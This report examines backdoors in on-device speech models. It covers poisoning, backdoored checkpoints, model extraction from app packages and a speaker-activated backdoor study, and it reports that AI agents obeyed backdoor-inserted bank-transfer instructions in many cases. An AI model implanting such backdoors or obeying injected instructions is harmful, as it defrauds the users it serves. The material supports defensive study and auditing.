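# Backdoor risks for on-device speech models in mobile apps

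## What is a backdoor in a speech model that runs on a phone?

A backdoor in a speech model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce an output the attacker chose whenever the audio contains a trigger. The trigger can be a sound, a particular voice or a property of speech such as its pitch. On all other audio the model behaves almost as it would without the backdoor, so the backdoor is hard to notice in everyday use. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) cites a common example from image classification, in which a street-sign classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a certain sticker is on it.

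Many phone apps now run speech models on the phone rather than on a server. This keeps recordings private, gives quick answers and works without a network, but the developer also loses control of the model. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, points out that outsiders can extract the model from an app, study it, alter it and rebuild the app with the altered copy.

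### From a spoken word to an action

Suppose an app recognises ten words and someone says "stop". The microphone turns the sound wave into a varying voltage. A converter then measures that voltage thousands of times a second and stores each measurement as a number, which is called sampling. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* that the converter must sample at least twice as fast as the highest frequency it needs to capture. Speech recognisers usually work at 16,000 samples a second, so the recording can include frequencies up to 8,000 hertz.

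Most of those 16,000 numbers have little to do with which word the person said, so the app computes acoustic features, a compact description of the sound. It cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures each frame's energy in different frequency bands, producing a spectrogram. A further step compresses this into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a few numbers per frame that describe the overall shape of the spectrum. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) used 25-millisecond frames starting every 10 milliseconds, which turned a one-second clip into a sequence of just under a hundred short vectors.

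The model takes these vectors and returns a score for each of the ten words. Koffas and colleagues ran this whole process with a backdoored recogniser on an Android phone, using a test app they adapted from an official TensorFlow Lite example. The app recorded one-second clips and displayed any word with a probability of 50% or more. In a finished product, ordinary program code then acts on the label, for example by stopping the music when the label is "stop". Because that code receives only the label and not the sound, anyone who controls the label can control the action without changing anything else in the app.

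### What a false output can do

The harm a backdoor can do depends on the model's task. In keyword spotting, the model recognises a small fixed set of words, such as a wake word or a command, and a false output is a command that nobody gave. That may be trivial in a music player but serious in an alarm system. Li and colleagues report that Siri sometimes woke up when people nearby said "Are you serious?" They say an attacker might use an assistant that wakes this easily to transfer money, buy virtual goods, or send the owner's family fake messages asking for cash.

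Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. The model compares a new recording with the owner's stored profile and computes a similarity score, and the app accepts the speaker if the score exceeds a threshold. If a backdoor trigger raises a stranger's score above the threshold, the app gives the stranger access to the account. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), backdoors in these systems can "silently override identity checks". In a related task, speaker identification, the model picks the speaker from a fixed list. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) covers attacks on both tasks.

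Transcription gives an attacker the most options, because the output is free text. Krčo and colleagues trained backdoored transcription models to misreport one chosen person. The simplest version replaced whatever that person said with a fixed phrase. Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, did this on 90.2% of the main target's clips, but on only 50% to 68% of clips for four other targets. A second version added or removed a "not" and succeeded on 35% of the clips that allowed such an edit. A third appended a request for a $5,000 bank transfer on 93.2% of clips. The researchers then gave samples of these altered transcripts to four AI agents, GPT-4o and three Claude models, with access to a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. The experiments used recordings and model files, not a phone app, but an app that passes its transcripts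 to an agent would have the same weakness.

Word error rate, the usual quality measure, is a poor way to detect an added "not". It is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken, so an extra "not" in a twenty-word sentence gives a rate of 5%, the same as a misheard "the".

### The definition in symbols

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on the audio x, and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the desired one. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on clean pairs (x, y), where y is the correct label or transcript. An attacker wants something more. Let T(x) be the same audio with the trigger, and t the target output. Backdoor training then minimises

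average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over clean pairs + λ · average of ℓ(f(T(x); θ), t) over triggered inputs

where λ is a positive weight. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary speech, and the second installs the hidden rule. In transcription, t can depend on what the person said, for example the true transcript with a "not" inserted. Only one or two words then differ from the truth, and the second term gives a weak signal, which is why Krčo and colleagues multiplied the loss on the changed words by 50.

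In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples with a trigger and a false label to the training data, and the developer's own training then minimises both terms. The weight λ becomes the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, which can be tiny. For the networks closest to what a phone would use, Koffas and colleagues poisoned at most 80 of roughly 13,600 training clips for their ten-word recogniser, or 0.59%, which makes λ about 0.006. Both terms can be small because ordinary speech hardly ever contains the trigger, so learning a special response to it has little effect on how the model handles other speech. The network in their phone test had only 284,778 weights, which was enough to learn both the ten words and the backdoor.

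An adversarial example can produce the same false output as a backdoor, but the attacker leaves the weights θ unchanged and searches for a small change δ to a recording such that f(x + δ; θ) = t. A backdoor attacker changes the weights beforehand and can then use a trigger that would have no special effect on a clean model. Defenders have to distinguish the two because comparing the model file on a phone with the developer's original will expose a backdoored replacement, but it won't stop adversarial examples or reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

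Two related attacks also fall outside the definition. One is poisoning that only makes a model worse, which has no trigger. The other, described by Huang and colleagues, inserts malicious code into the step that prepares images for the model in Android apps. This also makes the app's results worse, but it leaves the model unchanged, so inspecting the model would not reveal the tampering.

### Measuring a backdoor

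Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without a trigger, that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that yield the attacker's output. Take a ten-word recogniser that gets 900 of 1,000 clean clips right before an attack and 899 after it, while 495 of 500 clips with the trigger give the target word:

- clean accuracy before the attack: 900 / 1,000 = 90.0%
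- clean accuracy after the attack: 899 / 1,000 = 89.9%
- attack success rate: 495 / 500 = 99.0%

A developer who checks only clean accuracy will see no cause for concern. With 1,000 test clips, chance alone moves the figure by about one percentage point, ten times the drop in the example. Koffas and colleagues also found little change in their small ten-word network, which had a clean accuracy of 90.13% without poisoning and 90.14% with 80 poisoned clips. In a larger network with 30 words, clean accuracy fell from 95.14% to 93.52%.

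Attack success rates also need careful interpretation. The 500 clips in the example should exclude any in which the speaker really said the target word. Otherwise, if all ten words were equally common, a model with no backdoor would output the target word for about a tenth of the clips, and these would count as successful attacks. Koffas and colleagues compute the rate on their entire test set, so a small part of any score they report is not due to the backdoor. A rate measured on digital files can also fall sharply when the trigger has to travel through the air from a loudspeaker to the phone's microphone.

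For transcription, word error rate on clean speech replaces clean accuracy as the measure, and attackers often fail to keep it nearly unchanged. Krčo and colleagues' backdoor raised the word error rate of Parakeet, an NVIDIA recogniser, by at most 1.57 percentage points across three test sets. On one of those sets, Whisper-medium's rate rose from 6.69% to 13.24%, which a careful developer would notice. They also counted how often the backdoor was triggered by the wrong speakers. This never happened with Parakeet on their main test of other speakers, but one smaller general-purpose audio model produced the attacker's phrase on 26% of the clean clips in another test set, often enough that the backdoor would soon be discovered.

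### The path from training to the phone

A speech model passes through several hands before it processes its first command, and each of them is a possible point of attack.

| Step | What happens | Who could tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The developer collects or downloads labelled recordings | Contributors to a public dataset, or its host |
| Training or download | The developer trains a model, pays a service to train it, or starts from a checkpoint, a saved set of weights | An insider, the training service, the checkpoint's publisher |
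| Conversion | A tool rewrites the model in a phone format and often quantises it, storing each weight with fewer bits | The supplier of the tool or of a ready-converted file |
| Packaging | The build system puts the model into the app package, the file in which the app is delivered | An insider, or an intruder on the build machine |
| Installation | The user installs the app | Someone who has repackaged the app and distributes the copy |
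| Update | The app or the operating system fetches a newer model | Whoever controls the server, or can alter an unprotected download |

An attacker can reach the most people by tampering at an early step. A backdoored checkpoint can enter every app that builds on it, while a repackaged app harms only the people who install that copy. Altering an app on one's own phone is easier but harms nobody else.

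Conversion also deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* that the file on the device may differ from the source model in numerical precision and organisation, so tests of the source model don't cover the file that ships. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in which a backdoor is inactive at full precision and activates only when the developer quantises the model.

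An attacker who has tampered with the model still needs the trigger to reach the phone's microphone. Huang and colleagues consider control over a phone's input a less practical assumption than tampering with the model, because users normally decide what their phones record. This is only partly reassuring for speech models, because a microphone picks up whatever is playing in the room. In the attack by Krčo and colleagues, the victim's own voice is the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to be near the phone.

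### Model formats and speech functions in 2026

On Android, the most familiar model files end in .tflite. They belong to LiteRT, Google's software for running models on devices, formerly called TensorFlow Lite. According to Google's *Build once, run everywhere*, more than 250,000 applications use LiteRT. ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, is a common format for moving models between frameworks. Apple's long-standing format is Core ML, whose files end in .mlmodel. Apple announced a successor, Core AI, in June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026). According to Apple's *Core AI*, the new framework runs on iOS 27 and later and uses .aimodel files, and developers should use Core ML for models other than neural networks, such as decision trees.

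Who supplies the model matters more for security than its format. Some apps include their own model. In its LiteRT instructions, Google tells developers to put the model file in the app's assets on Android or in the app's bundle on an iPhone, and it offers a sample Android app that recognises speech live from the microphone. Apple's *Integrating on-device AI models in your app with Core AI* allows either a bundled file or a download over the network. Argmax, a company that sells speech software to developers, uses a download for WhisperKit, so the model arrives after the user has installed the app.

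Other apps use a model supplied by the operating system. Apple's developer talk *Bring advanced speech-to-text to your app with SpeechAnalyzer* presents the transcription service that arrived with iOS 26 and that Notes, Voice Memos and Journal already use. The model stays in system storage and runs outside the app's memory. According to Apple's *AssetInventory*, the system downloads the model from Apple's servers, updates it and shares it between apps.

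Android's standard recogniser is likely to stream audio to remote servers, according to Google's *SpeechRecognizer*, and an app must request the on-device version separately. For a newer interface, still in alpha, Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists a basic mode for most devices with Android 12 or later and an advanced mode, which uses a generative model, for the Pixel 10. That model is Gemini Nano, which runs in a system service that also keeps it up to date, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*.

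An app that relies on Apple's or Google's speech-to-text service has no speech-to-text model in its package for an attacker to copy or replace. A backdoor would have to enter through Apple's or Google's own training, storage or updates, and it would then affect every app that uses the service. Attackers without that access have to target models that apps supply themselves. Apple's and Google's services turn speech into text, so an app that also checks who is speaking needs another model, which may well be in the app package.

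## What can someone read out of an app that contains a speech model?

An app package is easy to open. On Android it is a zip archive containing the app's compiled code and the images, fonts and other files the code uses (Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues, *Smart at what cost?*, 2021). The model is usually one of those files. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), it is typically stored in the assets folder or among the app's raw resources, depending on the framework.

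Someone who unpacked an app with the ten-word recogniser from the previous section would probably find a .tflite file of about one megabyte, at four bytes per weight. Next to it might be a text or JSON file listing the ten words in the order of the model's outputs. This list alone would show which commands an attacker could target. Another folder would hold a native library, a file of machine code that runs the model.

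File names don't always identify a model. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) manually checked 100 apps for *Mind Your Weight(s)* and found that 24 followed no clear convention for naming model files. The most common file extension in their collection was the generic .bin. Researchers therefore also look inside the files. A TensorFlow Lite model has the letters TFL3 near its start, and native libraries contain text specific to each framework. For *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) searched for such text, so they could recognise an app that uses a model even when they couldn't find the model itself.

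iPhone packages take more work to obtain, because Apple doesn't hand out app files to outsiders. For *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) used scripts that downloaded apps as an ordinary user would, and then extracted the packages. After that, they searched for model files much as others had done on Android.

### What the model file contains and what it lacks

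A complete, unencrypted model file contains the model's layers, its weights and the shapes of its input and output, because a phone can't run the model without them. Suppose the ten-word recogniser takes 98 rows of 40 numbers and returns ten numbers. Someone reading the file could guess that the app cuts a one-second clip into 98 overlapping frames and computes 40 acoustic features for each.

The reader could not tell from those shapes which frequency bands the features cover or how the app scales them. The app's code often computes the features, and that code is harder to read than a model file. Other speech models take raw sound samples and compute the features themselves, so their files include this step.

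The labels may also be missing, in which case a reader can tell that the seventh output scored highest but not which word it stands for. This is a small obstacle for keyword spotting, since anyone can feed the model recordings of likely commands and see which output rises. The lack of training data in the file is a more serious gap, at least for an auditor, because nobody can search the package for poisoned clips.

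The most detailed public example of a speech model read in this way is the network that detects Siri's wake word. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) recovered it from a system image of iOS 26.1 and found that it was a five-layer transformer with 163 output classes. Apple had quantised its weights to 8 bits, which made the file smaller but no harder to interpret.

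Apple's filter for text messages in US English takes a block of numbers as input, and the researchers in the same study never found the component that turns a message into those numbers. They had to invent a substitute, and they warn that their test results for this filter are therefore only approximate. An outsider who had a speech model but not the code that computes its input features would face the same problem.

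The filter's decision threshold, 0.85, could be read from a settings file stored with the models. If a speaker verification app stored its threshold the same way, an attacker would know what score a trigger has to reach.

Apple's Core ML format is a weaker exception to this than it once seemed. Hu and colleagues called its models "gray-box" because an outsider could read the layers but had trouble getting the weights. Agyemang and colleagues found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems, and converted 155 of 855 compiled Core ML bundles into a form that ordinary desktop tools can load.

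The count of 368 is somewhat generous because in 43 of the 281 weight files behind it, including 13 wake-word files, the sampled values were all identical, which is poor evidence of readable weights. The researchers needed system images or a jailbroken device (one without Apple's usual restrictions), and they did not study App Store apps. But those apps use the same compiled format, so a developer shouldn't rely on the format to hide a model.

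A developer can also expose a model through the app's version for another platform. Hu and colleagues found 62 models that apps shipped in Core ML format on the iPhone and in TensorFlow Lite format on Android, with the same layers and weights in both.

### How many models researchers have extracted

Several teams have opened large numbers of apps and counted the models. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) looked for TensorFlow Lite models in image-related categories of Google Play for *Robustness of on-device Models*. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same in vision-related categories for *THEMIS*, a tool that marks models so their owners can recognise stolen copies. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (2022) covers popular apps from several markets.

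| Study | Source of the apps | Apps examined | Models found | Audio or speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Google Play, September 2018 | 16,500 | 176 extracted from 71 apps | 24 apps use audio |
| Sun and colleagues | Google Play and two Chinese stores, published 2020 | 46,753 | 6,522 in 1,468 apps | 88 apps recognise speech |
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | Google Play, image-related categories | 62,822 | 267 in 101 apps | No count |
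| Almeida and colleagues | Google Play, April 2021 | 16,653 | 1,666 in 342 apps | 15 of 1,531 models |
| *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* | Several Android markets, published 2022 | About 15,000 | 3,845 in 3,064 apps | No count |
| Hu and colleagues | Apple App Store, up to September 2022 | 2,907 | 1,883 in 334 apps | 10 of 420 models |
| Huang and colleagues, *THEMIS* | Google Play, vision-related categories, published 2025 | 63,121 | 1,366 in 403 apps | No count |

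These rows are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues sought out apps likely to contain models, so their 334 out of 2,907 overstates how common models were on iPhones. Of the 2,312 top free apps in their collection, 190 (about 8%) contained a model. The two studies led by Yujin Huang are the most comparable. Their samples were almost the same size, and the number of apps with TensorFlow Lite models rose from 101 to 403, although the categories differed somewhat.

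Many of the models are copies, so the total count is a poor guide to how many separate models an attacker or auditor would need to study. Only 318 of Almeida and colleagues' 1,666 models were unique, and 182 of the 267 in the 2021 study were identical files from a Google vision library.

Sun and colleagues found that 4,254 of 6,522 models, or 65%, were unencrypted, and that 602 of their 1,468 apps, or 41%, encrypted none of their models. Only 47 of the 178 Google Play apps used encryption, a lower share than among the Chinese apps. In the *THEMIS* sample, 21 of 1,366 models were encrypted, but that search relied on standard file names and may have missed encrypted models with unusual names.

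### How many of them handle speech

In the two studies that sorted extracted models by task, only three models clearly dealt with spoken words. Almeida and colleagues could identify the task of 1,531 models, of which two recognised speech, one spotted keywords and twelve recognised sounds in general. All ten audio models in Hu and colleagues' sample recognised sounds.

The larger figures from Xu and Sun are counts of apps, not models. Xu and colleagues worked out how each app uses deep learning from its description and contents, and they report 18 apps that use it for speech recognition in a table but 14 in the text. Sun and colleagues inferred what an app does largely from its libraries.

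One reason for the low numbers is that apps at the time usually sent speech to a server. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that used remote models, and 1,075 of them used language services such as speech recognition and speech synthesis. Another reason is that Android packages were limited to 100 megabytes when Almeida and colleagues did their study, so developers had to deliver large transcription models separately. Almeida and colleagues found no models in the extra files delivered through Google Play's own channels, but they couldn't see downloads from developers' servers. A package search would also miss a model that WhisperKit downloads after installation.

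There seems to be no newer count of speech models in third-party apps. The task figures date from April 2021 for Android and September 2022 for the iPhone, before most of the speech functions described in the previous section existed, so they are a poor guide to 2026. *SoK*, a July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues, gives no new count and notes that security research on phone models still concentrates on images. Agyemang and colleagues have recent numbers, but only for Apple's system. On a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, they counted 320 model files, of which 32 belonged to voice services such as text-to-speech, 17 to sound analysis and 6 to Siri.

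### Reading an encrypted model from memory

Encryption hides a model's contents, but someone inspecting the app can still tell that the model is there. Encrypted data looks random, with all 256 possible byte values about equally common, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte. Sun and colleagues classed a model file as encrypted if its entropy was at least 7.99. Unencrypted model files typically had an entropy between 3.5 and 7.5.

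Encryption also stops protecting the model when the app uses it. The phone can't compute with encrypted weights, so the app first decrypts them into memory. Someone who controls their own phone can watch the app do this and save the decrypted copy.

Sun and colleagues tried to recover models from 82 apps as they ran. The main difficulty was getting the apps to use their models, because many asked for a local phone number or a bank account. They managed this with 29 apps and recovered models from 18 of them, or 62%. In most cases they captured the model when the app freed the memory holding it without erasing it first. Other apps used the same models, so the 18 successes affected 347 apps in total.

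None of the listed recovered models handles speech. Most analyse faces, identity cards or photos. There is little reason to think speech models would be harder to recover, since the method depends on how the app handles memory, not on what the model does. Speech models are also easier to trigger, because giving a voice command takes less effort than completing a loan application.

The later *THEMIS* study shows that a model copied from memory isn't always usable. Many copies lacked a description of their inputs and outputs, or details of the processing before and after the model. Huang and colleagues filled these gaps by recording the data the app exchanged with the model while it ran. They recovered 19 of their 21 encrypted models this way, while Sun and colleagues' method recovered 7 of the same 21. The sample is small, and all the apps came from vision-related categories.

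Some developers compile the model into program code instead of storing it in a separate file. According to the *SoK* survey, researchers have reconstructed models from such code too. Others have inferred a model's layers from the phone's power consumption while the model was running.

### Does a readable model expose users to a backdoor?

Copying a model doesn't affect anyone else's phone, but the copy helps an attacker build a backdoored replacement. The replacement must accept the same input and return the same outputs in the same order, or the app will malfunction. Starting from the original weights is also the best way to keep the replacement accurate on ordinary speech. Researchers have built backdoored versions of image models from real Android apps, as a later section describes. But the attacker still has to get the altered file onto the victim's phone and get a trigger to its microphone.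 The *SoK* survey also says that being able to read a model on a phone does not make the whole system exploitable.

Being able to read a model helps an attacker more directly with adversarial examples, which don't require altering the model. In the 2021 study, Huang and colleagues attacked image models from ten Android apps. When they knew which public model a developer had started from, their attacks succeeded more than three times as often as blind attacks. Hu and colleagues later fooled ten Core ML models with an average success rate of 75%. There is therefore good evidence that reading a model leads to attacks on it, but that evidence comes from adversarial examples against image models, not from backdoors or speech models.

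An app built on a backdoored checkpoint contains the backdoor whether or not anyone can read the model. The checkpoint's publisher could search app packages to find which apps use it, and an auditor could run the same search to warn those apps' developers.

The 2021 study has a method that would serve both. It treats each model as a list of layers, each with a name, a shape and a data type, and finds the longest sequence of layers that two models share in the same order. The structural similarity is

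2 × number of matching layers / total number of layers in both models

If a speech model from an app and a public checkpoint have 20 layers each and 18 match, their structural similarity is 36 / 40 = 0.9. If this score is above 0.8, the method then compares the weights. It divides the length of the longest unbroken run of layers with identical weights by the number of layers compared. If the first 15 of 20 layers are identical, this second score is 0.75, and the developer has probably retrained only the last few. After setting aside the 182 identical models, the researchers found that 52 of the remaining 85 had a structural similarity above 0.8 with a model on TensorFlow Hub, a public collection.

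These scores can give an auditor a reason to investigate, but they can't establish whether a model has a backdoor. Changed weights may come from honest retraining or from a backdoor, and a perfect match would look reassuring even if the original checkpoint had a backdoor. Renaming the layers also spoils the structural comparison. To investigate further, the auditor can test the model offline with thousands of sounds, if they compute the acoustic features correctly, or play sounds to the running app. Either test can miss a backdoor, because the attacker needs only one working trigger, and it may be one that nobody has thought of.

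Encryption makes this imbalance worse because it hampers broad audits more than it hampers a determined attacker. An attacker targeting one app can spend days getting its model out of memory. An app store that wants to check thousands of apps would have to install each one, find the voice feature and run it, unless developers provided the unencrypted files. Sun and colleagues judged it impractical to run tens of thousands of apps just to see which ones download models.

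Downloading the model after installation has a similar effect, because the app package then contains no model to inspect. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that had the libraries for running a model but no model. Someone who controls the phone can usually still copy the model once it has been downloaded, but the developer can replace it at any time without releasing a new version of the app. Different phones may also receive different models. Apple has a system for delivering variants of its own models, and its message filters for Indian and US English have different architectures.

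An audit of a downloaded model therefore applies only to the file that was checked, so the auditor should record that file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file does. Frequent updates also hinder attackers, since the next download may overwrite a replacement model they have planted.

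## How can a backdoor enter before the app is built?

An attacker can get a backdoor into the developer's model by poisoning the training data, publishing a backdoored checkpoint for developers to download, or exploiting the step that converts a finished model for the phone. Researchers have backdoored speech models through poisoned data and checkpoints, but the evidence on conversion comes from image and text models. Once the backdoor is in the developer's model, the attacker doesn't have to alter anything on anyone's phone, because the developer signs the app, the store delivers it, and every update installs the backdoor again.

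### Poisoned training data

Poisoning requires the least access. The attacker changes a small share of the clips in a dataset and waits for someone to train on it. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) identifies crowdsourcing as a realistic way to do this, because speech datasets often consist of recordings uploaded by the public. The attacker in that work knows nothing about the model's architecture, weights or training.

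*GDBack* (2026) makes the same assumption for speaker identification. The attacker adds a trigger to randomly chosen clips and labels them all as one person. The trained model then identifies any speaker as that person whenever the speech contains the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) applies the idea to emotion recognition, using a quiet trigger generated by a text-to-speech system.

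Developers can find false labels by listening to their training clips. In the data for a ten-word recogniser, a poisoned clip might contain the word "left" but have the label "stop". Anyone who plays it will hear the mismatch, even if the trigger is inaudible. But few developers listen to much of their data. Koffas and colleagues needed at most 80 poisoned clips among roughly 13,600. With 80 in the set, a developer who played 200 random clips would have about a 69% chance of playing a poisoned one, and a developer who played 50 would have about a 25% chance.

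A more thorough check would be to run a trusted recogniser over the whole dataset and list the clips where its output differs from the label, although the list would also include accidental errors. This works less well for emotions, because people often disagree about whether a voice sounds angry or just loud.

An attacker can also poison training data without changing any labels. *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) altered only clips that already belonged to the target class. In the ten-word example, every poisoned clip would contain the word "stop" and a faint trigger, and would be labeled "stop". The model learns to associate the trigger with "stop", and the trigger can later outweigh the word a person actually says.

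An arbitrary sound makes a weak trigger when few clips are poisoned. Lan and colleagues therefore used a substitute model, trained on separate recordings, to compute a trigger, and adjusted its loudness for each clip. Across four models and two datasets, the attack success rate was above 95% in most cases. In a listening test, 68% of participants judged the poisoned clips to be clean, compared with 78.4% for clips that were clean. A developer would therefore have trouble identifying poisoned clips, even by listening carefully.

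Many published attacks assume more access than someone uploading clips to a public dataset would have. Of the four earlier attacks that Lan and colleagues compare with their own, three required access to more than the target class's clips, and two of those also required access to the model. High success rates in such experiments are better evidence of what an insider or a dishonest training service could do than of what a stranger contributing recordings could do. The experiments also don't test whether poisoned clips would pass a dataset's own checks, such as volunteers reviewing one another's recordings.

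### A compromised checkpoint

Training a large speech recogniser from scratch costs more than most app developers can afford, so many start from a checkpoint. An attacker who publishes one controls every weight in it. They can choose the training data and the loss, train several versions and publish the one that looks most normal. But they can't control what the developer does next, such as fine-tuning the checkpoint (training it further on new data).

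Checking the file's hash doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, because the hash only confirms that the developer received the file the publisher uploaded. The developer can compare the checkpoint's word error rate with the original model's, and can also test for backdoors directly with methods that a later section covers.

A backdoor can also enter through one component of a larger model. Many speech systems reuse a published encoder, the part that turns sound into an internal representation for the rest of the model. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) covers attacks on the WavLM, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper-medium encoders. For all but Whisper, the researchers retrained only the top 15 of 24 layers. A developer who trains the other components on clean data could still inherit a backdoor from the encoder.

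### A backdoor that responds to one person's voice

The speaker-activated backdoors that Krčo and colleagues described in October 2026 enter by this route. Their attacker could be a dishonest model provider, an insider or anyone else with access to the fine-tuning process. The attacker also needs some public recordings of the victim, whose voice serves as the trigger.

The training had two phases. A recogniser normally learns to ignore who is speaking, since the same words should produce the same transcript in any voice. The first phase counteracted this by further training the model on 28,539 audiobook clips by 251 readers to identify the reader as well as transcribe the words. For Whisper and Parakeet, the researchers then removed the small layer that identified the reader, so the finished checkpoint had the usual structure, with no extra part for a developer to find.

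In the second phase, the model trains on a mix of the victim's speech with false transcripts and other people's speech with ordinary transcripts. For the victim's speech, the researchers used only two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning model. They tested the trained model only on real recordings from sessions they had not used in training.

The attack success rate was 90.2% on Whisper-medium and 97.0% on Parakeet when the victim was the actor Judi Dench. Without the cloned speech, Whisper-medium's rate was 72.6%. Tripling the real speech to six minutes raised the 90.2% rate only to 91.2%, so a short interview or a few online videos would give an attacker enough of a person's voice. These figures are averages over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points for Whisper-medium, but an attacker can discard runs with low success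 rates.

The first phase mainly makes the backdoor harder to notice. When the researchers trained with the second phase alone for the same number of steps, the fixed phrase appeared about as often. But Whisper-medium's word error rate on LibriSpeech, a test set of audiobooks, was 5.43% instead of 4.15%, and the backdoor responded to more of the wrong people. The first phase mattered more for the subtler attack that adds or removes a "not". Without that phase, the attack's success rate fell from 35.0% to 12.6%.

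### What a developer could notice about it

Whether a developer notices the damage to ordinary transcription depends on the test set. The backdoored model looks best on LibriSpeech, a popular choice, because the first phase trains on recordings from the same collection. Whisper-medium's word error rate there rose only from 3.46% to 4.15%. It rose from 12.48% to 16.21% on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches, and almost doubled on the FLEURS test set. Testing a suspect checkpoint on speech that its publisher is unlikely to have used is therefore more likely to reveal the damage. This would work less well for Parakeet, because the backdoor hardly affected its word error rate.

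False activations are another possible clue. The Whisper-medium backdoor produced the attacker's phrase on 1.7% of clips from a random group of other speakers, and never on the three transcription test sets. Voices similar to the victim's triggered it more often. When the victim was Naomi Watts, 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar voices activated the backdoor in Whisper-medium. With Judi Dench as the victim on Whisper-large, all 22 false activations among speakers with the same accent came from two people. A developer who tries the app with a few colleagues will therefore probably miss the problem, even though it makes the app unusable for an occasional customer.

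The backdoor also worked on poor-quality audio, though less often. Its success rate on Whisper-medium fell from 90.2% to 81.4% when background noise was added to the test recordings, to 83.5% with moderate echo, and to 53.2% when the sound was limited to the frequency range of a telephone line. The researchers applied these changes to digital files and did not record the speech with a phone.

In the bank-transfer experiment, a transfer required the speech model to insert the instruction and an agent to obey it. Roughly 45% to 77% of what the victim said to Whisper-medium would lead to a transfer, depending on the agent.

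Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba that accepts both audio and text, added the instruction less often, for 77.4% of clips. But GPT-4o then made the transfer in 94.8% of tested cases. The agents received the instruction as part of the user's message, so nothing about its source marked it as suspicious. An attacker may need only one successful transfer, and Krčo and colleagues point out that a backdoor that activates less often could be harder to notice.

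### Results by model size

Most of those main results come from Whisper-medium and Parakeet, but phones tend to run smaller models because their memory and battery power are limited. Krčo and colleagues also tried to make eight models output the fixed phrase for four other actors.

| Model | Average success | Range across the four targets | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 25.9% | 6.0% to 66.1% | 0.0% |
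| Whisper-medium | 59.8% | 48.5% to 70.6% | 0.2% |
| Whisper-large | 86.8% | 70.7% to 96.0% | 0.9% |
| Parakeet | 61.9% | 38.1% to 80.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 32.0% | 8.3% to 50.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 20.5% | 3.8% to 43.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 18.0% | 5.2% to 48.3% | 1.3% |
| Voxtral-Mini 3B | 19.0% | 6.8% to 24.3% | 1.0% |

Larger Whisper models were much easier to backdoor, so the 90.2% figure overstates the threat to an app that uses Whisper-small. But size doesn't fully explain the differences. Among the Qwen models, the attack succeeded most often on the smallest, and Parakeet, with 600 million weights, was more vulnerable than any Qwen model.

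A low activation rate can also be a risk, because people use a voice app many times. Suppose a backdoor has a 6% chance of activating on each utterance, the worst result for Whisper-small, and that these chances are independent. It would then have about a 71% chance (1 − 0.94²⁰) of activating at least once in 20 utterances. It would ruin few transcripts, but one activation could be enough to insert a fraudulent instruction, if a small model could learn to do so. The researchers tried that attack only on Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B.

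Koffas and colleagues' far smaller keyword spotter learned to respond to an added sound, so these results don't mean that small models resist backdoors in general. Recognising one person's voice in any sentence is a harder task, which may be why Whisper-small did it poorly. Krčo and colleagues did not test a keyword spotter or run any of their models on a phone.

### Why unchanged checkpoints are the exposed case

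The study's most encouraging result came from further training on clean speech. The researchers fine-tuned backdoored checkpoints for two of the targets on either VoxPopuli or VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity recordings. The table gives the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and target | Before | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without the target | VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
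| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

A developer who adapts Whisper-medium to medical vocabulary or a regional accent might therefore remove the backdoor without knowing it was there. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, fine-tuning often left much of the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning reliably removed it only when the new data included correctly transcribed recordings of the target's voice, and a developer has no way of knowing whose voice to include.

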